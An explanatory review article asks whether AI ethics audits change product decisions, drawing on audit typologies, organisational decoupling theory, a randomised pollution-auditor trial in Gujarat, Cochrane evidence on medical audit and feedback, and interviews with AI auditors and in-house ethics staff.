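# Do AI ethics audits change product decisions, and under what conditions?

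## What an AI ethics audit is and which product decisions it could change

An AI ethics audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated ethical criteria such as fairness, privacy or safety, and produces findings and recommendations. Companies began publishing lists of AI principles around 2016, as reports of discriminatory and intrusive systems became more frequent. Critics soon objected that such lists do not stop anyone from releasing a harmful product. Auditing, which has a long history in finance, offered a way to check what a company does against what it has promised. Large technology companies now employ their own auditors, consultancies sell audits as a service, and journalists, academics and campaigners audit systems from outside.

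An audit doesn't guarantee that a product changes, because a company can launch it even after an auditor finds a serious problem. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some of them led to the consequences the auditors wanted. Determining when audits change products first requires defining what counts as an audit and what counts as a change.

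### Audits, assessments and evaluations

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) defines an AI audit as a process in which an auditor evaluates an AI system against specific criteria and gives findings and recommendations to the company under audit, the public, or another party such as a regulator or a court. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) builds on this definition and adds that, where there is little law to audit against, the criteria often come from the company's own principles or from industry standards. A company that writes the criteria has some say over what the auditor can find.

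A risk assessment (or impact assessment) usually comes earlier than an audit. Before or while engineers build a system, assessors ask what could go wrong and for whom. For a hiring tool, they might list unequal selection of men and women as a risk; an auditor would measure the selection rates. In finance, risk assessment is one part of planning an audit, and Schiff and colleagues keep that distinction for AI, although the auditors they interviewed often used the two terms interchangeably. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the European Union, instead lists algorithmic risk assessment as one of five types of audit.

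Evaluation is narrower than either. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one phase of an audit, alongside discovering which harms to look for, communicating the results and pressing for changes. If nobody compares a test score with a standard or reports it, the test is an evaluation but not an audit.

### What auditors examine and whom they work for

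In an algorithm audit, the auditor tests the data, performance or outputs of a particular system. In a governance audit, the auditor looks at how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible for what, which reviews a project goes through and whether anyone keeps an inventory of models. Of the 23 organisations in the study by Schiff and colleagues, ten did governance audits, five did algorithm audits, four did both and the other four sold software. An algorithm auditor can report that a product fails a particular test, which bears directly on whether to launch it. A governance auditor might report that nobody in the company has the authority to stop a launch, which changes no product immediately but could change many later.

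Auditors also differ in their ties to the company. A first-party auditor works inside it, a second-party auditor is a contractor, and a third-party auditor has no contract with it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues give examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, contracted the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. The news organisation ProPublica, which had no contract with Northpointe, showed that the firm's risk scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

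Auditors further from the company tend to have less access. In the same researchers' survey, no first-party auditor lacked necessary access to the data or technical parts of a system, while 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked it. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so the percentages are rough. But first-party auditors share an employer with the people whose work they judge, and the public seldom learns what they found or whether anyone acted on it. Ojewale and colleagues still count them as independent if they work outside the product and engineering teams.

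Researchers use "internal" and "external" inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call a hired auditor internal because the auditor is under contract to the company, while Schiff and colleagues call the same auditor external because the auditor is not an employee. The terms first, second and third party avoid this ambiguity, though companies can use them loosely too. The hiring-software firm pymetrics marketed an audit as "third-party" even though it had funded the audit and its own employees had co-authored it, and researchers protested in an open letter.

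### From planning to reporting

Schiff and colleagues found that AI ethics auditors, like financial auditors, plan an audit, perform it and then report on it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of the steps within those stages. Its authors, most of them at Google, wrote the procedure for first-party auditors examining a product before launch. They illustrate it with a fictional consultancy that has two clients, one wanting a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and the other a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

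Planning covers scoping and mapping. In scoping, the auditors confirm which ethical principles apply, review the intended use and write a social impact assessment. They hardly examine the system at this stage. In mapping, they work out who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing and ranking the ways a product could fail. The photo booth might exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. The screening tool's failures are far worse because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger.

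Auditors first collect the documents that the product team should already have. These include model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and datasheets, which provide similar information about datasets. Any missing document counts as a finding. The auditors then test the system with inputs they expect to make it fail, and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity.

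In the reporting stage, which Raji and colleagues call reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping step and work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. Leadership can then use that plan when deciding about deployment. Schiff and colleagues treat the follow-up as a separate step after the audit. For the photo booth, the fictional company might retrain the model on more diverse faces, leave the smile trigger off until a customer opts in, and then approve the product. It might stall or cancel the child-abuse tool.

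This procedure leaves open how large a gap in a model's performance between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask this and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. In the audits that Schiff and colleagues studied, the party that requested the audit made the final choice of threshold, and therefore decided which gaps counted as failures.

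### The decisions an audit could affect

| Decision | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Cancel | Stops work on the product before launch |
| Delay | Holds the launch until it meets some condition, such as retraining |
| Restrict | Launches to fewer users, for fewer uses, or with a feature off by default |
| Alter | Changes the model, the data, a cut-off score or the interface |
| Release | Launches as planned |
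| Release with monitoring | Launches and tracks results against a stated limit |
| Withdraw | Takes a live product or feature out of use |

The table includes release because a clean audit report may persuade a hesitant company to launch. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes repairing a system from abandoning it, since some critics object to a system's existence and no adjustment would satisfy them. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of AI incidents, 85% of which were abandoned after deployment. Products quietly dropped during development rarely enter such a database, so these data probably understate how often companies abandon systems before deployment.

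Companies can connect a concern to one of these decisions in several ways. A release gate is a checkpoint that a product must pass before launch or before a wider launch. Escalation, which can be required or voluntary, means passing a concern to someone with more authority. An incident report records harm or near-harm from a system in use and goes to a team within the company or to a regulator. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 18 of 43 auditors said they needed access to these reports but lacked it.

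### The chain from finding to decision

For an audit to change a flawed product, five steps have to succeed in turn. The auditor has to get enough access to ask the right question, and then has to find a problem. The finding has to reach someone with authority over the product, that person has to decide differently because of it, and the change has to last. As an illustration, if each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

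An auditor's access determines which questions they can investigate. An auditor who can only send applications to a hiring tool and read the scores will learn nothing about how recruiters use those scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or organisation by one part of it.

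Auditors often lack the authority to make companies act on their findings. Of the 43 auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked about unmet needs, 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 53% lacked the power to require specific changes before launch. Most auditors in the survey (80%) had recommended changes that the company did not make. Refusal is therefore a common experience, but the 80% includes auditors who were refused only once, so the share of recommendations refused could be much lower.

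A successful fix can stop working as companies adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes may also make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining continuous monitoring with new reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident.

### A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.70

Take an invented company that has built a tool to screen job applicants. It wants customers in New York City, where the law requires yearly audits of such tools, so it hires an auditor. The auditor runs the tool on 1,000 past applications, 500 from each of two groups. The tool selects 200 people from group A (40%) and 140 from group B (28%). The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

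0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

The four-fifths rule, a familiar benchmark, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Birhane and colleagues cite it as an example of a precise audit standard. Its official backing in the United States may be weakening. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Sample size also matters. Had the tool selected 10 of 25 people from group A and 7 of 25 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance could easily explain the gap, whereas chance is a very unlikely explanation with 500 people in each group.

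If the auditor reports the problem to the data science team and they file the report, the tool launches with a ratio of 0.70 and nobody with authority hears about it. If a release gate sends the report to the head of product, she could cancel the tool, delay the launch while engineers retrain it, or restrict it to jobs for which the ratio is above 0.80. She could also launch it unchanged and have someone check the ratio every month, though that adds little unless a low ratio would lead to action.

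The company could alter the tool to meet the 0.80 benchmark by raising group B's selection rate or lowering group A's. If group A's rate stays at 40%, group B's must rise from 28% to 32%, which means selecting 160 people from group B instead of 140. Cutting group A's rate to 35% would also meet the benchmark, since 0.28 ÷ 0.35 is 0.80, but the tool would select no more people from group B than before.

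Suppose the engineers do it properly and the ratio rises to 0.82. Four months later they update the model with newer hiring data, and the ratio falls back to 0.71. Whether a researcher recorded a success or a failure would depend on whether they checked before or after the update.

### What would have happened anyway

In the most encouraging version, the auditor reports 0.70, the engineers retrain the tool, and it launches at 0.85 and stays there. Even this sequence doesn't prove that the audit changed the decision. The engineers may have already scheduled the retraining because the tool was picking weak candidates, in which case it would have launched at 0.85 without the audit. Saying that the audit changed the decision is a claim about what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

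Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and miss an effect that an audit had. Suppose the tool's ratio was 0.55 in the spring, and the team raised it to 0.70 because they knew an auditor was coming. If the company then ignores the report and launches, the audit appears to have had no effect, even though preparing for it raised the ratio by 0.15. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI developers may respond in this way, investing in stronger safeguards earlier because they expect an independent review.

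Cancellations are especially hard to attribute to an audit because companies seldom have only one reason for them. Chappidi and Singh sorted the causes of their 91 public cases into six categories. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases, feedback from affected people and critics in 48, legal concerns in 38 and technical or data problems in 26; the average case fell into more than two categories. Their survey of practitioners yielded only 12 abandoned projects, and the most common reasons for abandoning those were problems in development. The difference is unsurprising because an incident database collects controversies. Johnson and colleagues, who used public sources to study 40 campaigns against algorithms, suspect that shareholder pressure and financial projections also drove some decisions without appearing in the record. When a company cancels a product after an audit, the audit may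 have caused the decision or may only have given the company a respectable excuse to drop a product that was already over budget.

Birhane and colleagues define an audit's impact as change that results directly from it, which they acknowledge is hard to detect and measure. They also counted media coverage as impact, so their results don't show how many products changed. Comparing an audited product with its launch plan from before the audit, or with a similar unaudited product, would give better evidence. Randomly assigning auditors to companies would give the best evidence, because the unaudited companies would show roughly what the others would have done without an audit.

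## What theory and randomised trials from other fields predict

Researchers have run very few experiments on responsible-AI practice, so the best experimental evidence about audits comes from other fields. Economists have randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories in India, and medical researchers have run hundreds of trials in which some clinicians received an audit of their work and others did not. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about why an organisation would accept an audit and then carry on as before. Their theories help explain what the trials found, and they lead to different predictions for AI.

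### The box-ticking argument

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, as well as to help managers coordinate complicated tasks, which was the usual explanation. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many offices, policies and procedures that seem loosely connected to their work. For example, a company with a safety department looks responsible to banks, customers and courts whether or not the department makes anything safer, and looking responsible helps the company to survive.

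The formal structure an organisation is expected to have often interferes with its work. Organisations can escape this conflict through decoupling, which means letting their formal policies differ from what their staff do every day. Because an inspector might notice the difference, Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid inspection where they could and make it ceremonial where they couldn't. They also expected accreditors, trustees and government agencies to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since that is more predictable than checking.

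None of this requires anyone to lie. Employees assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, quietly fix what goes wrong, and maintain a confidence that Meyer and Rowan called "in no way fraudulent". Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm did not coordinate its response centrally, the gap could be deliberate or emerge without planning.

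Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car, but nobody can easily prove that a school has produced a bad graduate, so people judge the school by its accreditation. A hiring tool is more like the school, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and can't tell how the tool treated everyone else.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied similar reasoning to audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, because systems leave records that are easy to check. Organisations respond by producing more records, and people take comfort from the result. The AI equivalent would be a governance audit confirming that a company has a fairness policy, a fairness committee and signed minutes, while nobody measures what the product does.

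The United States banned employment discrimination in the 1960s without making clear what employers had to do to comply. According to Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. In *Working Law* (2016), she called such offices and procedures symbolic structures and argued that employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. If she is right, a law that requires AI audits but leaves their content vague could end up requiring only what companies already do.

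The legal scholar Ari Waldman has made a related argument about privacy. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises it as the claim that technology companies produce extensive privacy documentation while limiting how far their privacy staff can engage with products. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raised a similar concern about AI audits in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Audit washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means using a weak or vague audit to make a system look trustworthy. On this view, a bad audit can be worse than none because customers and regulators may relax when they hear that a system has been audited.

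The writers above all describe companies that do less than their policies promise. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between means and ends has become more common and has greater consequences. A company with this gap follows its policy but doesn't get the intended result. Suppose a company requires its hiring tool to reach an impact ratio of 0.80, and its engineers retrain the tool until it does. Recruiters then interview the extra candidates from group B but rarely hire them. Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals.

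### How a formal procedure might gain force

Employees can hold a company to a rule even if it adopted the rule only for show. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on research about "institutional entrepreneurs", people who try to change an organisation from the inside without much formal power. These people build coalitions, look for resources and describe what they want in terms of rules and priorities that their managers already accept. If a company has promised to audit every hiring tool, for example, an engineer who thinks one is unfair can ask to see its audit instead of relying only on her own opinion.

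Employees also have to interpret rules. When a company changes its content policy, an engineer has to decide what the new wording means for the ranking system, which gives a fairly junior employee some say over whether the policy matters. But this influence is fragile. In the studies of privacy, security and design staff that Ahlawat and colleagues review, employees won small or one-off changes but struggled to alter how product teams made decisions.

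András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a new budgeting procedure largely for show. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who understood the procedure. The new staff believed in it, and as they gained influence the agency began to use it in earnest. One agency is weak evidence for a general theory, but the mechanism could plausibly apply to a technology company that hires an ethics team to please its critics and ends up with staff who believe in the work.

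*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) makes the most developed case for AI audits specifically. Mökander calls AI ethics audits "ethics-based auditing" and rests the case for them on three ideas: that regular, transparent procedures contribute to good governance, that looking for risks during design prevents harm, and that an independent auditor will judge more objectively.

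Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi have also argued that audits work by prompting deliberation at set points in development. If they are right, an auditor would not need the power to stop a launch in order to change a product. Suppose she asks the hiring-tool team, before it chooses its training data, whom the company rejected in the past and why. The team might pick different data after discussing the question, and her report would contain no finding about it.

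Mökander's thesis draws much of its new evidence from an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander concludes that well-designed audits help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks, but that auditing has significant conceptual, technical and institutional limits. Much like Goodman and Trehu, Mökander warns that without established practices, outsiders can't easily verify a company's claim that an auditor has examined its system, and the claim may create a false sense of security.

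### What each side would expect to see

Decoupling and its opposite would leave different traces in a company's files, its products and the lives of the people its products affect.

| If this is happening | Audit paperwork | Product decisions | Results for the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and practice have come apart | Complete, and much the same across companies | The same as without an audit | Unchanged |
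| Means and ends have come apart | Complete, and steadily growing | Altered to satisfy the audited measure | Little or no improvement |
| The procedure is gaining force | Perhaps ceremonial at first | Altered more often as time passes, sometimes before any report | Better, provided the criteria are sound |

A researcher who visits a company only once, a year after its first audit, may not be able to tell these situations apart, because full audit files and unchanged products would fit both Meyer and Rowan's account and the early years of Tilcsik's agency. Repeated visits would help. It would also help if believers in audits and sceptics both stated in advance what would count as a real change and how long it should take. Otherwise, believers can always ask for more time and sceptics can dismiss any change as cosmetic.

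If Mökander and Floridi are right, the team may change the product while answering the auditor's questions, so a researcher would also have to start watching before the audit begins.

The middle row counts against treating a changed product as proof of success. An audit can lead a company to delay a launch, retrain a model and lower a cut-off score without helping the people the audit was supposed to protect.

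### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required certain highly polluting plants to hire environmental auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to practise.

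But the plants chose the auditors and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would cost about 40,000. This suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and the regulator's staff gave the reports little more than a formal review. The system is a clear example of what Meyer and Rowan meant by ceremonial inspection.

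Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the money.
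- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the backcheckers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors appear to have written down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

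Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the reform. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions from plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (a standard deviation expresses how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate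 shrank to 0.11, although they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

About 57% of readings were within the legal limit under the old system and 60% under the new one, a difference that chance could explain. The reduction in pollution seems to have come almost entirely from the most polluting plants, though the estimates for particular pollution levels are imprecise.

The likely explanation is how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or ordered a disconnection from utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading of up to one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor and little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

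The reform fixed the early steps in the chain from finding to decision, in which an auditor finds a problem and tells someone with authority. The later steps still depended on what that person was willing to do.

The trial has limits that matter for any comparison with AI. It compared two kinds of audit and had no group of plants without audits, so it can't show how much the old system achieved, if anything. The researchers tested the four reforms as a package and did not randomise accuracy pay separately, though reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when that pay began, which suggests it had an effect of its own. Roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, even though the official penalty was closure. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.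 They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Audit and feedback in health care

In medicine, "audit and feedback" means measuring how clinicians perform against a professional standard and showing them the result. A hospital might count how often each doctor orders an unnecessary scan and send each doctor the figures. Many of the trials compare clinicians who received audit and feedback with clinicians who did not, a comparison the Gujarat study lacked.

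*Audit and feedback* (2026) is the latest edition of a review by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers 292 randomised trials, with evidence up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of them, and the trials most often concerned prescribing or ordering tests.

The typical effect is small. Across the 177 trials with suitable data, audit and feedback increased recommended practice by a median of 2.7 percentage points compared with no audit and feedback. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the trials showed no improvement or a decline. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials, the average gain was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. If doctors followed a guideline for 60 patients in every 100, audit and feedback might raise that to between 63 and 66. The reviewers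 rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

The estimate has fallen as trials have accumulated. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* reports a median gain of 7 points in the 2003 edition, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports 4.3 points in a later edition with 140 trials. The reviewers extracted the data afresh for the newest edition, so its estimate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier two. Still, two decades of further research haven't suggested that the method is more effective than it first appeared.

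Cochrane also examined which kinds of feedback went with larger gains. Feedback worked better when it:

- concerned the individual clinician's own practice, not a team's
- compared the clinician with top performers or a benchmark (a comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference)
- involved a local champion whom the clinician already knew
- included conversation as well as written material
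- came with an action plan and help in carrying it out.

Gains were also larger where initial performance was poor and where clinicians received other support, such as training or reminders. Education accompanied audit and feedback in more than half of the groups studied, so it presumably accounts for some of the headline figure.

Most of these patterns come from comparing one trial with another, so other differences between the trials could explain them. The patterns can also change between editions of the review. The 140-trial edition associated repeated feedback with larger effects, but the newest associates it with smaller ones, which surprised the reviewers. Trials that tested two designs against each other give firmer support for comparing clinicians with their peers and for helping them identify the most important problems and act on them.

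### What carries over to AI

Pollution auditors in Gujarat skewed their reports in the plants' favour because the plants hired them, paid them and could replace them. The same conflict of interest arises when a company commissions a second-party audit of its own AI system, because it has the same power over the auditor. A regulator or an industry fund could assign and pay AI auditors instead. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which is probably the case at most AI companies.

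Backchecks could carry over too, at least for some tests. A second auditor could rerun a hiring tool on the same applicants and check whether the impact ratio is the same. Because engineers might update the model between visits, the company would have to preserve the exact version of the tool and the data that the first auditor used, and give the second auditor a faithful copy. Duflo and colleagues recognised a similar problem in Gujarat, where plants knew the auditors' visit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days.

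The medical trials seem to favour less independence. Doctors responded better when feedback involved someone they already knew, whereas the Gujarat reform cut the ties between auditor and plant. But polluters wanted to hide bad results, while most doctors in the trials presumably had no strong reason to hide theirs and mainly needed to know what to do differently. An AI company may have both problems, so it might be wise to have an outsider whom the company can't dismiss judge the product and a trusted colleague help the engineers fix it.

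The measurement is the hardest part to carry over to AI ethics audits. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and backcheckers measured them at the same point in the plant with the same standard procedure. The auditors' readings differed widely from the backcheckers' and on average favoured the plant, so the researchers could reasonably conclude that the auditors had misreported. For many ethical criteria, a similar difference between two audits would not support that conclusion.

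Suppose that a company tests its hiring tool on 500 applicants from each of two groups, and that 250 people in group A and 150 in group B could do the job well. The tool picks out exactly those people. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is:

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule reports possible discrimination. A second auditor compares the tool's error rates for the two groups, finds no errors in either, and reports that the tool is fair. To reach a selection-rate ratio of 0.80 without selecting fewer people from group A, the company would have to select 200 people from group B, 50 of whom could not do the job well. A third auditor might object that the measure of who could do the job well only summarises past managers' ratings, which may be biased.

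All three auditors could be honest. A backcheck would confirm the first two auditors' arithmetic, but neither that nor paying for accuracy would settle whose finding should decide the launch, because someone has to choose the criterion first. Where a law or contract has already set one, such as a required impact ratio, an AI audit resembles a pollution audit more closely than sceptics might expect. The Gujarat method would not work for a criterion such as "respect for human dignity", because there is nothing to check the auditor's finding against.

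The Cochrane review is a better guide to routine behaviour, such as how often engineers run a bias test, than to how often an audit will stop a launch. Doctors make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so a gain of three to six percentage points over thousands of prescriptions affects many patients. But a company decides only once whether to launch a particular product, and a slightly better average score on an internal checklist might never change that decision.

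Finally, the Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. In the year before the trial, it disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits. Few AI auditors are backed by anyone with similar powers. Even in Gujarat, honest reporting produced no clear improvement among plants unlikely to face a severe penalty, which is a reason to doubt that honest findings alone will change many AI products.

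## What auditors and in-house ethics staff report

Auditors and in-house ethics staff see more of what happens between a finding and a product launch than outsiders do. In interviews with researchers, most say that they can find problems in a product but that someone else decides whether to fix them. Their accounts help show where findings get lost and which arguments persuade the people with authority.

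### Why companies pay for audits

Between April and August 2022, Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people in seven countries who carry out or coordinate AI ethics audits. Of their 23 organisations, 18 audited other companies and five audited their own systems.

Most interviewees said clients wanted audits because of regulation. They most often mentioned the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal, so many clients were preparing for rules that did not yet bind them. The auditors disagreed about how seriously companies took regulation. One pointed out that companies had made little effort to comply with the EU's data protection law years after it passed, and expected them to make similarly little effort on AI rules for a while.

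Reputation was the next most common motive. Some clients called an auditor after a public outcry, and others had a senior leader who believed in the work. Few interviewees thought investors or company boards were pushing for audits. Motives also changed over time. An auditor in Singapore said that clients who start out afraid of the press or the regulator soon realise they don't want to use a model that isn't good enough.

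A client's motive affects what the auditor examines, because the client and auditor negotiate the audit's scope. Schiff and colleagues found that regulation often determined which tests clients asked for.

### What auditors examine and how they judge success

The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (how well people can understand why a system produced a result). Auditors usually tested a model's outputs and less often examined how people used those outputs. They spent most of their time with technical and governance teams, and only a few sought out members of the public.

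Auditors also put more effort into identifying risks than into reducing them, with some exceptions. One auditor described removing 20 input variables from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced the model's disparate impact. This is a clear case of an auditor changing a product, although the auditor was also doing an engineer's job. Several others built alternative models for their clients. When a fairer model performed worse, the client decided which model to use, just as it chose the thresholds.

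Many of these auditors doubted that their work was "true" auditing, because they also worked as consultants and hoped for more business from the same clients. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to please the plants that hired them. The AI auditors did not admit to softening findings, but few people would admit it in an interview.

Some clients weren't ready for an audit because they had no list of their models, or couldn't find the data or the people who had made the important choices. Auditors therefore spent much of their time persuading clients to keep basic records. Keeping records may make later audits possible, but it doesn't change the product under review.

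When the researchers asked auditors how they measured success, many said they had no specific measure, and some had never considered the question. Others mentioned a fairer or more accurate model, a finished report, or a client that acted on the recommendations. Hardly any had a defined standard, so we can't tell from the study what share of audits led to a change. Nearly every audit produced a technical report, but almost all were for readers inside the client company.

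One American auditor mentioned that several systems her organisation had audited were no longer in use. This might be the strongest effect in the study, but it might also be a coincidence, because companies often retire software and she didn't say that the audits were the reason.

### Why measuring is easier than fixing

In-house staff can see more of what happens after a finding than a visiting auditor can. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers, researchers, and product and project managers who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, all based in the United States. They asked separately whether ethics staff had established a practice, such as a required review before release, and whether that practice had changed any products.

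Participants had considerable success establishing practices. They typically developed a test for one product, showed that it was useful, and then built it into software the whole company used. One company added a fairness metric to its A/B testing platform, which engineers use to compare two versions of a product on real users. Every team running a test could then see the fairness results next to the business results. A participant who described this said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate challenge.

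Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over mitigating them. This is because measuring a problem rarely disrupts a product team's work, while fixing it can. For example, an ethics team might need only some data and a little of an engineer's time to find that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.70, and the launch would stay on schedule. Raising the ratio to 0.80 could mean collecting new data, retraining the model and missing the launch date, and that burden would fall on the product team.

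Ethics teams sometimes relied on a product team's goodwill even to measure a system. One ethics team could not access a version that matched what customers used, so it had to write its own scripts to collect the outputs.

An applied scientist recalled that a company brought their team in to help reduce problems before a major launch, and told them that they had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. This is one person's memory of one launch, but it shows that a company can have a formal review process and still decide to launch before anyone has reviewed the product.

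The same scientist described a partial success. An ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Neither a count of cancelled launches nor a count of all changes would show both that the limits were tightened and that the disputed feature was still released.

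Established release procedures gave ethics staff some influence, letting them require essential changes before a release and schedule less urgent ones for later. Participants said senior leaders read the documents closely and sometimes asked whether a team had picked only its best results.

Product teams generally preferred quick fixes. The applied scientist guessed that teams would choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten if responsible-AI staff were not involved. Another participant recalled that a company rushed to introduce a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems there. Participants at different companies also said that problems that dominated the news after a generative AI release had been known beforehand, but nobody had made fixing them a priority.

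Several participants did not want more power. They thought their job was to provide good information, which product managers should weigh against usefulness and cost. When asked how product teams reached their decisions, many participants admitted they didn't really know.

### Arguments that persuade product teams

Ethics staff can seldom give orders, so they have to persuade. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these staff mainly argued that regulation requires a change, that the change would improve the product, or that the company is in a crisis.

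Staff had the most influence on product decisions when they could cite regulation. One participant said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. Staff could also warn a product team about expensive lawsuits, which made a speculative harm more concrete.

Staff who argue from product quality present an ethical problem as an ordinary defect. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is unpleasant to use, so fixing it is good for business. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes the same tactic. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

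During elections or after bad publicity, companies worry more about what could go wrong and temporarily give ethics staff unusual authority to intervene. Some changes made during these periods last. For example, one engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content, developed for high-risk periods, led to a broader project.

Together these arguments lead to what Ahlawat and colleagues call "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Ethics staff can fix problems that the law covers, that annoy many users or that are already in the news, but have little hope of fixing others. A manager working on fairness said there was virtually no way to start work that would seriously hurt the product if ignoring the problem carried no legal risk in the near or medium term.

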